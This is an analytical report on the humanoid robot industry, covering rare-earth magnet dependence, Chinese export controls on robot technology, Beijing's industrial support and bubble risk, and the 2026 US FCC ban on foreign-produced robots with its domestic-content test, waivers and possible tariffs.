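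Making a million robots a year would take 2,000 to 4,500 tonnes of magnets, at 2 to 4.5 kg per robot. The world bought about 87,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium in 2024, according to Alden, and the two metals make up about 28% of a robot's magnets. If all of that metal went into similar magnets, world output would be about 307,000 tonnes. Factories outside China would make about 21,500 tonnes of that if China's share is 93%, as William Blair estimates, or 30,700 tonnes if it is 90%, as McKinsey estimates.

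| Material | Needed for a million robots | Annual supply outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Finished magnets | 2,000–4,500 tonnes | roughly 21,500–30,700 tonnes |
| Neodymium and praseodymium | 570–1,300 tonnes | about 7,800 tonnes refined |
| Dysprosium | 35–79 tonnes | negligible |

A million robots would therefore take between 7% and 21% of the magnets made outside China. The true share is probably higher, because some of the metal goes to other uses or is lost in manufacturing. Robot makers would also have to outbid existing customers. Electric vehicles alone use about 30,100 tonnes of these magnets a year worldwide, roughly equal to the higher estimate of all output outside China.

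Dysprosium is the tightest constraint, even though the amounts are tiny. Alden's figures assume medium heat resistance and a manufacturing technique that halves the dysprosium needed, so the real requirement could be higher. Even so, a million robots would use only about 1.2% of the world's combined supply of dysprosium and terbium, weighted by their effect. China would lose very little trade by refusing licences to every foreign humanoid maker, but far more by cutting off carmakers, which buy much larger quantities.

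### Could the United States cut off robot computers?

The United States also has leverage, because Chinese robot makers depend on Nvidia's Jetson boards. As of December 2026, US export controls still appear to focus on data-centre chips instead. One technical reason to treat the two differently is that Jetson boards are poorly suited to training large AI models. MERICS explains that they compute quickly but have relatively low memory bandwidth and can't connect to other chips. These limits don't determine how useful the boards are in a robot, so a government that wanted to restrict them to slow China's humanoid industry would need a justification other than AI training.

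Control of computing boards gives less leverage than China's control of magnets. Humanoid output is still so low that even AgiBot could store a year's supply of boards in a small warehouse. Chinese alternatives also exist. The carmaker XPeng designed its own Turing chips for its Iron humanoid, and D-Robotics, a spin-off from the car-chip company Horizon Robotics, sells computing boards for robots.

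Switching would still be slow for companies that develop and test their robots with Nvidia's software. But a ban would give Chinese chip designers a protected market, and Nvidia would lose many of the world's biggest humanoid makers as customers. The ban would probably delay Chinese robots by a product generation at most and do the most harm to firms that hadn't stocked up on chips.

### China's controls on AI and robot technology

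In October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or need approval to export. This catalogue is separate from the dual-use list that covers rare earths. MOFCOM published the draft in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), and public comment closed on 15 November. Until the government adopts a final version, companies must register before they export the listed technologies.

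The four groups of AI items are large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The announcement doesn't name robots, robot training data or robot hardware. For example, the draft would ban companies from exporting models trained on sensitive national data but let them export designs for stacked AI chips with approval, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

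Some robot models might still fall under the general AI items. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduces an interview in which a ministry spokesperson said that products made with the listed technologies would be exempt. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the ministry also exempts lightweight models that run on a local device. A finished humanoid with its control model on board would therefore probably need no approval under this draft. Installing a restricted large model on a foreign customer's servers would count as a technology export.

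Six weeks later, MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026) placed direct controls on robot technology. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need dual-use licences for certain legged robots, joints, software and know-how. The hardware rules apply mainly to robot dogs. A four-legged robot needs a licence if it passes any of several limits, such as a speed of 20 km/h or the ability to climb 30 cm. Two-legged robots are exempt unless they can join together to form a controlled machine. The rules cover only joints that are powerful for their weight and specially designed for a controlled robot, so ordinary humanoid joints are also exempt.

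Software and know-how have no such exemption. The rules cover operating systems, simulators, and data-collection and model-training systems designed for all types of legged robots. They also cover the technology behind dexterous hands, flexible joints, navigation and movement control, except movement control used in basic research. Radar Digital's *China restricts exports of robots and robotics software* (2026) likewise concludes that the software rules cover humanoids.

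China will thus let companies sell finished humanoids abroad without a licence, but require one for much of the knowledge needed to build them. A Chinese maker that opened a factory overseas would probably need licences for the designs and software it sent there. The exemption would be much less useful if the operating system inside an exempt humanoid needed its own licence, and the announcement doesn't specify whether it does.

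A Chinese ministry spokesperson justified export controls on certain legged-robot items by citing military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and promised to approve applications that meet the requirements (Xinhua, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*, 2026). Unitree's shares fell after the announcement (Stan, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*, 2026). The rules give China less leverage than its control of magnets does, because foreign developers already have American software for simulating and controlling robots. The rules are better suited to stopping rivals from acquiring Chinese designs.

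### Does using leverage weaken it?

Each use of export controls gives buyers a reason to find other suppliers. In July 2025, three months after China began requiring export licences for magnets, the US Defense Department agreed to invest in the American company MP Materials. The company announced a second magnet factory that would bring US capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, enough for at least 2.2 million humanoids if no other industry used the magnets. It expects to start commissioning the factory in 2028. Neo Performance Materials, a Canadian company, opened a magnet plant in Estonia in September 2025, but had begun building it before the controls. The two plants suggest that China's controls sped up a search for alternatives already under way.

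New magnet factories still depend on dysprosium. Alden identifies Brazil's Serra Verde mine as the only significant source of heavy rare earths outside Asia, and Western companies still have little capacity to separate them. Even for neodymium and praseodymium, refineries outside China process only half as much as the roughly 16,000 tonnes that mines outside China and Myanmar produce each year.

Robot makers can also design around the magnets. Motors with ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, are about 30% heavier for the same torque. The extra weight is tolerable in most joints but a serious problem in the hands. Higher gear ratios allow smaller magnets, though they require more of the precision gears that McKinsey expects to be scarce. Motors without magnets suit cars better than robots, because a robot using them would drain its battery just holding an arm still.

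China can slow this substitution. Its magnet makers are expanding, which could make it harder for new foreign plants to compete on price. If the October 2025 controls return in January, foreign factories may also lose access to Chinese equipment and engineers. China's leverage over finished magnets will probably begin to weaken around 2028, when the new American factory is due to open, but its control of dysprosium is likely to last longer.

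## How does China support its humanoid industry, and what has that produced?

The Chinese government set targets for humanoids before there was much of a market for them. In October 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) drew up its *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots*. According to TechNode's *China sets ambitious plans to mass produce humanoid robots by 2025* (2023), the ministry saw the robots as successors to computers, smartphones and electric cars. Ministries use guiding opinions, which aren't laws, to tell local governments and state bodies what to support.

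The ministry wanted China to mass-produce humanoids and have a secure supply of core components by 2025, Dang reported in the South China Morning Post. It also wanted two or three humanoid companies with global influence by then, according to Xinhua's *China aims to build innovation system for humanoid robots by 2025* (2023). By 2027, it wanted a reliable supply chain, world-class technology and robots working throughout the economy. The ministry chose electronics and car factories as the main places to start, according to Akin Gump's *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* (2023).

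Later policies put more weight on using the robots. MERICS traces the sequence from the 2025 government work report, the premier's annual statement of priorities, which called for faster development of embodied AI. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed plans for "AI Plus", a strategy for spreading AI through the economy. Robots are one of several "intelligent terminals" in that strategy. Related manufacturing policies aim to build pilot lines for humanoids and to double the number of robots per factory worker by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, then made embodied AI a top "new industry track".

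### How the support reaches companies

The largest sum is for venture capital. In December 2025, the government launched a national fund and three regional ones, which MERICS expects to invest 1 trillion yuan (€120 billion) over 20 years. That averages 50 billion yuan a year for all emerging technologies, including robotics. Chinese embodied-AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan from all investors in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *一批濒临死亡机器人公司的最后挣扎* (2026). The new funds are therefore too small and too slow to explain the boom by themselves, though they may matter more once other investors lose interest.

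Cities and provinces have their own plans. Shanghai's runs from 2025 to 2028 and aims for breakthroughs in algorithms, while Beijing's E-Town, an industrial district, subsidises people and companies that buy robots. Some local governments pay up to 30% of the cost of projects to develop automation technology. Even a 30% discount on the purchase price of an industrial humanoid would leave the buyer paying 210,000 to 350,000 yuan, based on MERICS's average prices. That is more than the 160,000 yuan at which Guotai Securities estimates a robot would break even.

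China also helps start-ups collect training data. Robot makers can't download examples of a hand folding a shirt the way chatbot developers download text, so somebody has to record them. Large centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate this work. *Statement by Max Fenkell* (Fenkell, 2026), testimony to the US Congress, describes warehouses where robots work up to 17 hours a day only to produce data. Fenkell works for Scale AI, an American company that sells training data and wants more federal attention to the subject. He cites the company's own estimate that the Chinese government invests $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in AI data of all kinds, 10 to 15 times as much as the US government.

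These centres are also important customers. Huxiu counted 218 publicly disclosed contracts for humanoids and embodied AI in China in the first half of 2026. Education and research bodies awarded about 55.5% of them, but most of the largest purchases were for data-collection and training centres built by government and corporate platforms. A robot maker can thus sell robots to a public project and then train its models on the data they record.

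Pilot lines help companies move from a prototype to a factory product. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the Innovative Development of Pilot Testing* (2024), translated by CSET, defines pilot testing as the transitional stage that turns a product in trial production into a full production process. In Hangzhou, an embodied-AI pilot base is raising 200 million yuan from its shareholders. A Unitree subsidiary is contributing 20 million yuan to keep its 10% stake, according to 证券时报's *股价反弹超70%，宇树科技，上市后首份业绩出炉* (2026).

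Regulators can also help by approving share sales quickly. The Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted Unitree's application on 20 March 2026, and its listing committee approved it 73 days later, a record according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). The sale raised about 6.1 billion yuan, more than three times Unitree's 2025 revenue.

### Why carmakers build humanoids

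Electric cars and humanoids both need batteries, motors, cameras and a computer that interprets the surroundings. Carmakers buy these parts by the million, which spreads the cost of tooling and development over far more units than any robot maker could sell. The carmaker GAC's GoMate robot uses batteries derived from electric cars, and XPeng's Iron navigates with algorithms from self-driving cars. MERICS credits this supply chain with helping companies such as Unitree develop products at less than half the price of foreign competitors' products.

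Carmakers also have factories where the robots can be tested. UBTech tests its Walker humanoids in electric-car plants, where they sort materials, inspect parts and assemble simple components. The battery maker CATL hosted a successful production-line test of Galbot's heavy-duty S1 in March 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *2026上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300% 前五均为中国厂商* (2026). A carmaker that builds its own humanoid can use it in its own plants first and find faults there without affecting outside customers.

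Car production does less to lower the cost of the scarcer parts, such as precision gears, roller screws and force sensors. Hands are a particular problem. HK01's *泡沫破裂？首批人形機械人獨角獸掀破產潮* (2026) reports that the price of one dexterous hand has fallen from around 100,000 yuan to under 10,000, partly because makers accepted simpler designs with fewer movements. The article argues that hands will not get cheaper with volume as quickly as batteries did, because workers still have to fit motors, gears, sensors and wiring into a very small space and then calibrate them.

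### Did China meet its targets?

China met its 2025 targets for output and companies but is much further from its 2027 goal of putting robots to work across the economy.

| Target in the 2023 guiding opinions | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Mass production by 2025 | Met on a small scale, with 12,800 robots made that year |
| Two or three globally influential companies by 2025 | Met by AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech |
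| Secure supply of core components by 2025 | Partly met, since makers still import high-end parts and rely on Nvidia |
| Deep integration into the economy by 2027 | Far off, with about 1,200 robots sold worldwide for production work in the first half of 2026 |

The figure of 1,200 comes from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, as reported by HK01, which counted only 700 in all of 2025. Counterpoint's figure is higher, with manufacturing and logistics taking 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026, or about 4,000 robots. Many of those are probably on trial or collecting data, which would explain why Frost & Sullivan's count is less than a third as high. A report from CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, gives the same percentages as Counterpoint, according to 金融界's *中国信息通信研究院人工智能研究所等发布报告，2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量超2.2万台* (2026). CAICT probably reused Counterpoint's data, so its report shouldn't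 count as independent confirmation.

Sales are growing quickly but have fallen short of the industry's hopes. The Chinese research firm GGII expects China to ship just over 50,000 humanoids in 2026, down from a forecast of more than 60,000 at the start of the year, according to Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027*. A Chinese industry forum claims that the country shipped over 40,000 in the first half alone (第一财经's *《2026年人形机器人产业发展报告》今天发布*). If both figures were right, China would ship only about 10,000 in the second half, yet Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 worldwide in the third quarter. The forum's number is probably too high or based on a much looser definition.

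China's humanoid exports are significant but smaller than customs data suggest. Chinese customs recorded more than 10,000 exports of "intelligent biomimetic robots" in the first half of 2026. IDC's figures imply that Chinese companies sold only about 4,200 to 5,500 humanoids abroad in that period, so the customs category must include many other machines, presumably including robot dogs. Unitree, which makes both humanoids and robot dogs, earned 44% of its main-business revenue outside China in 2025, which makes it unusually exposed to foreign import bans.

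The state's share of demand is harder to measure. IDC puts government data centres in one group with laboratories, classrooms and stages, and that group took about 69% of worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026. The group includes some private buyers, such as companies that rent out dancing robots, and excludes state-owned factories and power companies. The 69% figure therefore doesn't show how much of the Chinese market public money supports, though it clearly supports much of it.

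### Too many makers

In November 2025, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that the industry was getting crowded. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, said that China had more than 150 humanoid companies, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. Li worried that a glut of similar products would leave less room for research. The commission promised rules on how companies enter and leave the industry, along with more shared infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025). The commission was trying to steer the boom and gave no sign that Beijing would withdraw its support. In January 2026, China's industry ministry, MIIT, counted over 140 manufacturers and more than 330 models, according to a World Internet Conference article on China's new standards framework.

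With so many similar robots on sale, companies compete on price. GGII expects the price war to continue in 2027.

| Height of robot | Average price, 2026 | Forecast for 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.2 m | 20,000 yuan | 18,000 yuan | −10% |
| 1.2 to 1.6 m | 115,000 yuan | 110,000 yuan | −4% |
| Over 1.6 m | 268,000 yuan | 234,000 yuan | −13% |

If the average price of large robots kept falling 13% a year, it would drop below Guotai's 160,000-yuan threshold in 2030, but a robot that did only half a person's work would still be too expensive.

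Even Unitree, the most successful company, is under pressure. Its revenue rose 70% year on year in the third quarter of 2026, but its net profit fell 17% to 113 million yuan (胡, *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*, 2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, fell from 58% in the first quarter to 51% in the third (Z Finance, *宇树上市首份季报*, 2026). Competition only partly explains the lower profit, since Unitree also spent about 91 million yuan more on research than a year earlier, nearly four times the drop in profit. UBTech is in a weaker position, having lost 703 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of about 2 billion.

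At least 29 Chinese robotics firms have gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since the start of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years*. The list covers makers of all kinds of robots, including swimming-pool cleaners. Dataa Robotics, which made humanoids among other machines, had raised over 5 billion yuan and reached a valuation of 22.3 billion yuan before a court accepted its bankruptcy. OneStar, a humanoid start-up backed by the carmaker Geely, disbanded within six months of its founding.

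Infore Robotics attracted investors but struggled to satisfy customers. Ten months after its founding in 2020, it was worth $500 million and had backing from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It then won a contract worth nearly 90 million yuan to automate a light-bulb factory, but the system had still not passed final inspection two years after the deadline. A court ordered Infore to repay 26.9 million yuan and remove the equipment at its own expense. Infore had revenue of 4.33 million yuan in 2025 and entered liquidation in July 2026.

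GGII predicts that more than 15% of humanoid companies will close or be bought within three years. If exactly 15% of 150 companies did, more than 125 would remain. GGII values the Chinese market at 10 billion yuan in 2026, which would average about 80 million yuan for each remaining company. Unless sales grow very fast, more companies than that will probably have to close or be bought.

### Is it a bubble?

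Share prices are the best evidence that the industry is overvalued. Unitree issued its shares at 150.8 yuan, and they opened at 1,100 on 19 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026). By mid-October they had fallen to around 405 yuan, then rose 72% in under two weeks. Unitree warned investors that its shares were trading at 465 times its annual earnings, compared with an average of about 39 for its industry. The company's business did not change enough in those two months to justify such swings.

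Optimistic sales forecasts rely on AI improving. In October, JPMorgan raised its target for Unitree's shares from 300 to 995 yuan and nearly tripled its forecast for the company's humanoid sales in 2028, to 111,600. *宇树科技Q3营收同比增长69.93%，扣非净利润下降17.42%，研发费用激增249.58%* reports that the bank cited a remark by Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, that a breakthrough could come in one to three years. Wang had previously said it might take up to ten. He knows the technology well, but he also has a large stake in the company, and his revised estimate is weak evidence for such a large change in the forecast.

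The usual reply to the bubble argument is that electric cars went through the same phase. In *两年近30家机器人公司倒下* (张, 2026), Wang Han, a partner at the investment firm Laurel Ventures, argues that an industry has to go through an elimination round before it becomes real. The Chinese electric-car makers that survived their industry's elimination round became strong exporters. When a robot maker goes bankrupt, its competitors can hire its engineers and buy from its suppliers, so the government can get the industry it wants even if many investors lose their money.

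The comparison is fair about closures but leaves out demand. People already bought cars, so an electric model only had to be good enough to replace a petrol one. Humanoid makers still have to show that their robots can do a job better or more cheaply than a person or an ordinary robot arm. Bloomberg's coverage of the planning agency's warning, *中国警告:人形机器人行业存在泡沫风险* (2025), cites a less flattering precedent, bike-sharing, which was another Chinese investment craze and ended in a shakeout.

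Several of the best-known companies to fail recently date from earlier investment waves, around 2017 and 2021, so the recent bankruptcies have not tested the current generation. Most start-ups that raised money in 2025 and 2026 still have it. Funding fell to 33.3 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, 29% below the quarterly average for the first half, and the top 20 companies had taken 59% of the first-half total. Smaller firms will probably be tested in 2027, when many will need new funding and have few sales.

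### Links with the military and police

China's armed forces have shown an interest in robot dogs. "Robot wolves" appeared in Beijing's military parade in September 2025. At the congressional hearing where Fenkell testified, Matthew Malchano, a vice-president of Boston Dynamics, cited reports that robot dogs from Chinese companies, including Unitree, had carried machine guns in a joint exercise in Cambodia. Boston Dynamics competes with Unitree, but these events are on the public record.

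Malchano's evidence on humanoids is weaker. He mentioned videos of Chinese humanoids training for hand-to-hand combat, but his source is a magazine article about a public robot fight night. A kickboxing show demonstrates balance and sturdy joints, but it is little evidence of what an army could do with the robot.

Unitree describes itself as a civilian company, and MERICS finds that many other Chinese robot makers also try to distance themselves from military work. The US government has nevertheless restricted Unitree over alleged military ties (ChinaTechNews, *Unitree's Record IPO and China's Humanoid Robotics Industry*, 2026). Both positions could be partly right, because Unitree's robot dogs are sold openly and an army could use one without the company's help or knowledge. Its products are also used for security patrols, but this doesn't establish that the police are customers, since private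 guards patrol too.

Much of the remaining concern is inferred from China's policy of military-civil fusion. The policy gives the armed forces a route to useful civilian inventions, but it isn't proof that any particular company has supplied them. Military customers are not unusual in this industry. American forces use mobile robots to deal with roadside bombs, and Boston Dynamics sells to military agencies. The important difference is whether a company can refuse, and MERICS expects Chinese robot makers to find that increasingly difficult. A company's current lack of military customers is weak evidence of what it would do if the government asked.

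## How does the United States restrict foreign robots and support its own makers?

The United States restricts foreign robots mainly through its rules on radio equipment. Most electronic products need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import, market or sell them. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that poses a national security risk, and nothing on that list can receive a new authorisation. On 28 July 2026, the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices", a category that includes humanoids, to the list.

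The ban depends on where a company makes its robots, regardless of the company's nationality. It applies to German and Japanese robots as much as to Chinese ones, and even to some that American companies assemble in the United States from imported parts. Tariffs may follow, and Congress is considering limits on what the government can buy.

### How robots got onto the list

The decision came from the White House. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the FCC can add equipment to its list only after a determination from Congress, a national security agency or an interagency body with relevant expertise, and it must then do so. The White House convened such a body, which sent its determination on robots to the FCC on 27 July. The FCC published the listing the next day.

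The FCC's notice (2026) gives the agencies' two reasons. They concluded that reliance on foreign robots leaves the economy and national security exposed to supply disruptions. They also saw a cybersecurity risk, because someone abroad could take control of the robots or use them to watch Americans. The agencies based the cybersecurity concern partly on past hacking incidents, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

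Applicants for FCC authorisation must certify that their product is not on the Covered List. This was fairly simple when the list named companies such as Huawei, because applicants could look them up. A robot maker must now calculate what share of its parts, by cost, is American and, as Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* explains, base its certification on the result.

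*The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes a broader shift from listing high-risk suppliers to listing entire categories of foreign technology. Drones were the first category, in December 2025, followed by consumer routers in March 2026. Power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, joined the list on the same day as robots.

The robot ban covers every country and took effect at once. By contrast, a Commerce Department rule on connected vehicles applies only to those with links to China or Russia, and it covers software from model year 2027 and hardware from 2030.

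### Which robots the ban covers

A robot is an "advanced robotic device" if it meets all of these conditions:

- It moves on the ground.
- It works at a distance from a human operator, following commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking or ground station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings.
- It has a wired or wireless connection of at least 200 kilobits per second.
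- It uses software, on board or elsewhere, that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

Almost every humanoid on sale meets this definition. The minimum connection speed is low enough to cover any robot that streams video, and a cable counts as well as Wi-Fi. A maker can't avoid the definition by moving the control software to a remote server, because it includes remote software and AI model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A maker could avoid it by removing every network connection, but few customers would want a humanoid they couldn't update or supervise remotely.

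The definition also covers many household machines. According to K&L Gates, the FCC has confirmed that robot vacuums and lawn mowers count if they meet the conditions.

Connected vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, regulated medical devices and fixed industrial robots are exempt. The exemption for fixed robots covers ordinary factory arms. It would probably also cover a humanoid torso permanently bolted to a workbench, but not the same torso on a wheeled base. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* warns that nominally fixed machines that are easy to move may need careful analysis.

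Law firms disagree about whether the ban covers all automated guided vehicles, which carry materials around factories. Morrison Foerster lists them among the covered robots, but K&L Gates thinks some of them may fall outside the ban.

The listing doesn't cover parts sold separately, so an American company can still import actuators and batteries. The drone listing is stricter and covers eight categories of "critical components". A separate FCC rule, in force since 13 October 2026, restricts chips and other "logic-bearing" components from companies named on the Covered List. Within days, the FCC used the rule to block two products containing parts from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The July 2026 version of the list names no humanoid maker, so the rule wouldn't by itself stop an American company from using joints made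 by Unitree.

### What companies and owners can still do

The ban applies to new models. An existing model can stay on the market if the FCC authorised it before 28 July, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026).

| Situation | Position under the Covered List |
|---|---|
| New foreign-produced model | No authorisation without Conditional Approval |
| Foreign model authorised before 28 July 2026 | Import, marketing, sale and use can continue |
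| Security patch for an authorised model | Allowed until at least 1 January 2029 |
| Hardware change to an authorised model | Generally needs a separate waiver |
| Robot that someone already owns | Use can continue |
| Purchase or use by a federal agency | Unaffected |
| New robot that passes the domestic test | Outside the ban, but may need ordinary authorisation |

Whether a company can sell a humanoid depends on when the FCC authorised that model. If a company had stock of a new model on 27 July but no authorisation for it, it can't sell that stock. A Chinese humanoid that the FCC had already authorised can remain on sale for years, even while the maker's improved version can't be sold.

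Importers can currently bring in up to 4,000 units for research and development without the usual authorisation. The FCC proposed in July to cut this limit to 40 for foreign-produced robots, according to K&L Gates. That would still be enough for most laboratories to run an experiment.

### When an American robot counts as foreign

The robot rule's definition of "foreign-produced" comes from the Buy American rules, which the government wrote for its own purchasing. Under those rules, a product is domestic if it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75% for products delivered from 2029.

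A robot assembled in Ohio from $40,000 of components, $22,000 of them American, would count as foreign-produced because its American share is 55%. To pass the test, more than $26,000 of the components would have to be American now, and more than $30,000 from 2029. Wages for final assembly in Ohio don't help, because the test counts only components.

The company could replace some of its foreign parts, but American substitutes may cost more. If they do, the test becomes slightly easier to pass, because each replacement adds more in American costs than it removes in foreign costs.

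| Threshold | Foreign parts to replace if American ones cost the same | Foreign parts to replace if American ones cost twice as much | Added cost at double the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (now) | $4,000 | about $3,000 | about $3,000 |
| 75% (from 2029) | $8,000 | $6,400 | $6,400 |

At double the price, the total parts bill would rise by 7% to meet today's threshold and by 16% to meet the later one. K&L Gates gives the 2029 threshold as 70%, citing the FCC's FAQ, while Sidley, Morrison Foerster and Cleary Trade Watch give 75%. The robot rule refers directly to the Buy American regulation, so 75% is the safer number to plan for.

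Parts from allied countries count as foreign under the robot ban because it uses the civilian version of the Buy American rules, not the Pentagon's version, which credits components from certain partner countries. A strain-wave gear that Harmonic Drive makes in Massachusetts would therefore count as domestic, but an identical one from its factories in Japan would count as foreign, just as a Chinese gear would.

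Many American humanoids would probably fail the test. William Blair estimates that their makers buy 50 to 70% of their actuators from China, and McKinsey estimates that actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of parts. Multiplied together, these estimates suggest that Chinese actuators alone account for 20 to 42% of the cost of parts. The limit for all foreign parts together is just under 35%. At the middle of both ranges, Chinese actuators account for 30%, which leaves less than 5% for all other foreign parts. An onboard computer made in Asia, at 10 to 15% of the cost of parts, would exceed that.

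The Ohio company could pass the Buy American test more easily by buying complete actuators from an American factory. The rules count only the components that go directly into the finished product, not what those components contain, so the actuators' whole price could count as American even if the magnets and gears inside came from China. This gives companies a strong reason to assemble actuators in the United States but a much weaker one to make the parts that are hardest to replace.

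### The exception for off-the-shelf goods

Under another exception, Buy American rules waive the components test for "commercially available off-the-shelf" goods, which then only have to be manufactured in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices to Covered List* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's account of the robot rule both include this waiver. If they are right, a humanoid made in Ohio entirely from Chinese parts might count as domestic and escape the ban.

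The FCC's own guidance appears stricter. According to K&L Gates' summary, a robot qualifies "only if" American components exceed the 65% threshold. Sidley's detailed analysis doesn't mention the waiver.

Even if the waiver applies, a new robot may have trouble qualifying for it. Federal purchasing rules define an off-the-shelf product as one already sold in substantial quantities on the commercial market. A new model usually can't go on sale in the United States until the FCC authorises it, so it would have no American sales. A maker that had already sold the robot abroad would have a better case. Until the FCC settles the question, a company in the Ohio maker's position should assume that its robot is foreign-produced.

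### How a foreign robot can win approval

A company whose robot fails the domestic test can ask the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, for a Conditional Approval. The approval exempts a particular robot, or a class of robots, from the Covered List. The company can then apply to the FCC for an ordinary authorisation.

Applicants must identify every owner with at least 5% of the equity, give the nationality of directors and senior executives, and disclose any foreign government financing or influence. They must also submit a detailed bill of materials with each component's country of origin, name suppliers they couldn't easily replace, and state who controls the robot's software updates.

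The application must also include a plan to start or expand production in the United States, with dates, planned spending, new jobs and added factory space in square feet. A company with a secure robot could therefore be refused because it had no credible plan to build an American factory. Companies have to report their progress every quarter. If a company knowingly breaks the terms or misleads the government, it loses the approval and can never apply again.

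Applications close on 1 January 2028. The government has set no deadline for deciding them, and the ban still applies while a company waits. After the closing date, a start-up with a new foreign-produced robot could not apply for its own approval unless the government reopened the process. Established companies may be better placed, because an approval can cover a class of devices, such as those from one producer.

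The department has granted some approvals, including two for robots, but neither was for a humanoid. On 9 September 2026, six weeks after the ban began, the FCC (2026) announced exemptions for certain routers and robots. The robots were four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) describes them as the first ground robots to complete the process. By 25 September, ANSCER Robotics had also won approval for mobile robots that lift and tow loads in factories and warehouses (Automation World's *ANSCER Robotics Wins Conditional U.S. Approval For Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026)).

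Chinese humanoid makers have little chance of joining them. Morrison Foerster considers an application "highly unlikely" to succeed if the supply chain relies significantly on China, even with a large commitment to American production. In other product categories, most successful applicants have had headquarters in the United States or an allied country. Allied humanoid makers often need Chinese parts too, especially magnets, so being based in Germany or South Korea won't be enough if officials apply the supply chain standard strictly.

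### Updates, repairs and the Intel waiver

The ban almost prevented owners of existing robots from receiving security patches. Since December 2025, FCC rules have barred equipment on the Covered List from using the simplified procedures for changing a product after authorisation, and software updates can count as such changes. When robots were added to the list, the rule would have blocked updates to models that were still legal to sell.

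On the same day, the FCC issued a waiver that lets robots authorised before 28 July keep receiving software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers (*Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions*, 2026). The waiver lasts until at least 1 January 2029 and covers security patches and updates that keep a robot working with new operating systems.

It is less clear whether the waiver covers updates that give a humanoid new abilities. Developers improve these robots largely by replacing the control model, so a software update might enable a robot that could only carry boxes to sort parts. Such an update is not a security patch, nor is it clearly necessary to keep the robot functioning. If the FCC reads the waiver narrowly, authorised foreign humanoids will remain legal but gradually fall behind newer models.

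The general waiver does not cover hardware changes, which created a problem for the American chipmaker Intel. The company has used automated guided vehicles to move materials inside its factories for more than 20 years. Hess (2026) reported in *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* that Intel was concerned that losing equipment updates could hinder chip production in the United States.

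Intel asked for relief from the ban on 16 October 2026. It had found no proven American alternative that met its needs, and expected replacement to take years, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026). Intel applied as a precaution because it wasn't certain that the ban covered its vehicles.

Six days later, the FCC granted Intel a one-year waiver to keep using and servicing the vehicles named in its request, and to make specified modifications to them. Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026) reports that the regulator aimed to prevent "potential disruptions" to chipmaking services for Intel's customers. Wiley's alert identifies the Intel waiver as the first to allow hardware modifications to an already authorised robot.

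The decision suggests that the FCC will move quickly when the ban threatens another national priority. A smaller manufacturer with an ageing fleet of foreign robots would find it harder to make that argument. Intel's waiver will expire long before the company expects to be able to replace its vehicles.

### Tariffs that may follow

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to restrict imports after the Commerce Department finds that they threaten to impair national security. In the second half of 2026, the Commerce Secretary sent President Trump the results of an investigation into robots and industrial machinery. Trump responded on 28 October with the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026).

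The proclamation begins 180 days of talks with trading partners and imposes no tariff yet. The talks can run until late April 2027. If they fail, the president can impose tariffs or quotas.

Robot models authorised before July 2026 can still enter the country despite the FCC ban, but a tariff would make them more expensive. A tariff could also apply to parts, which the ban doesn't cover.

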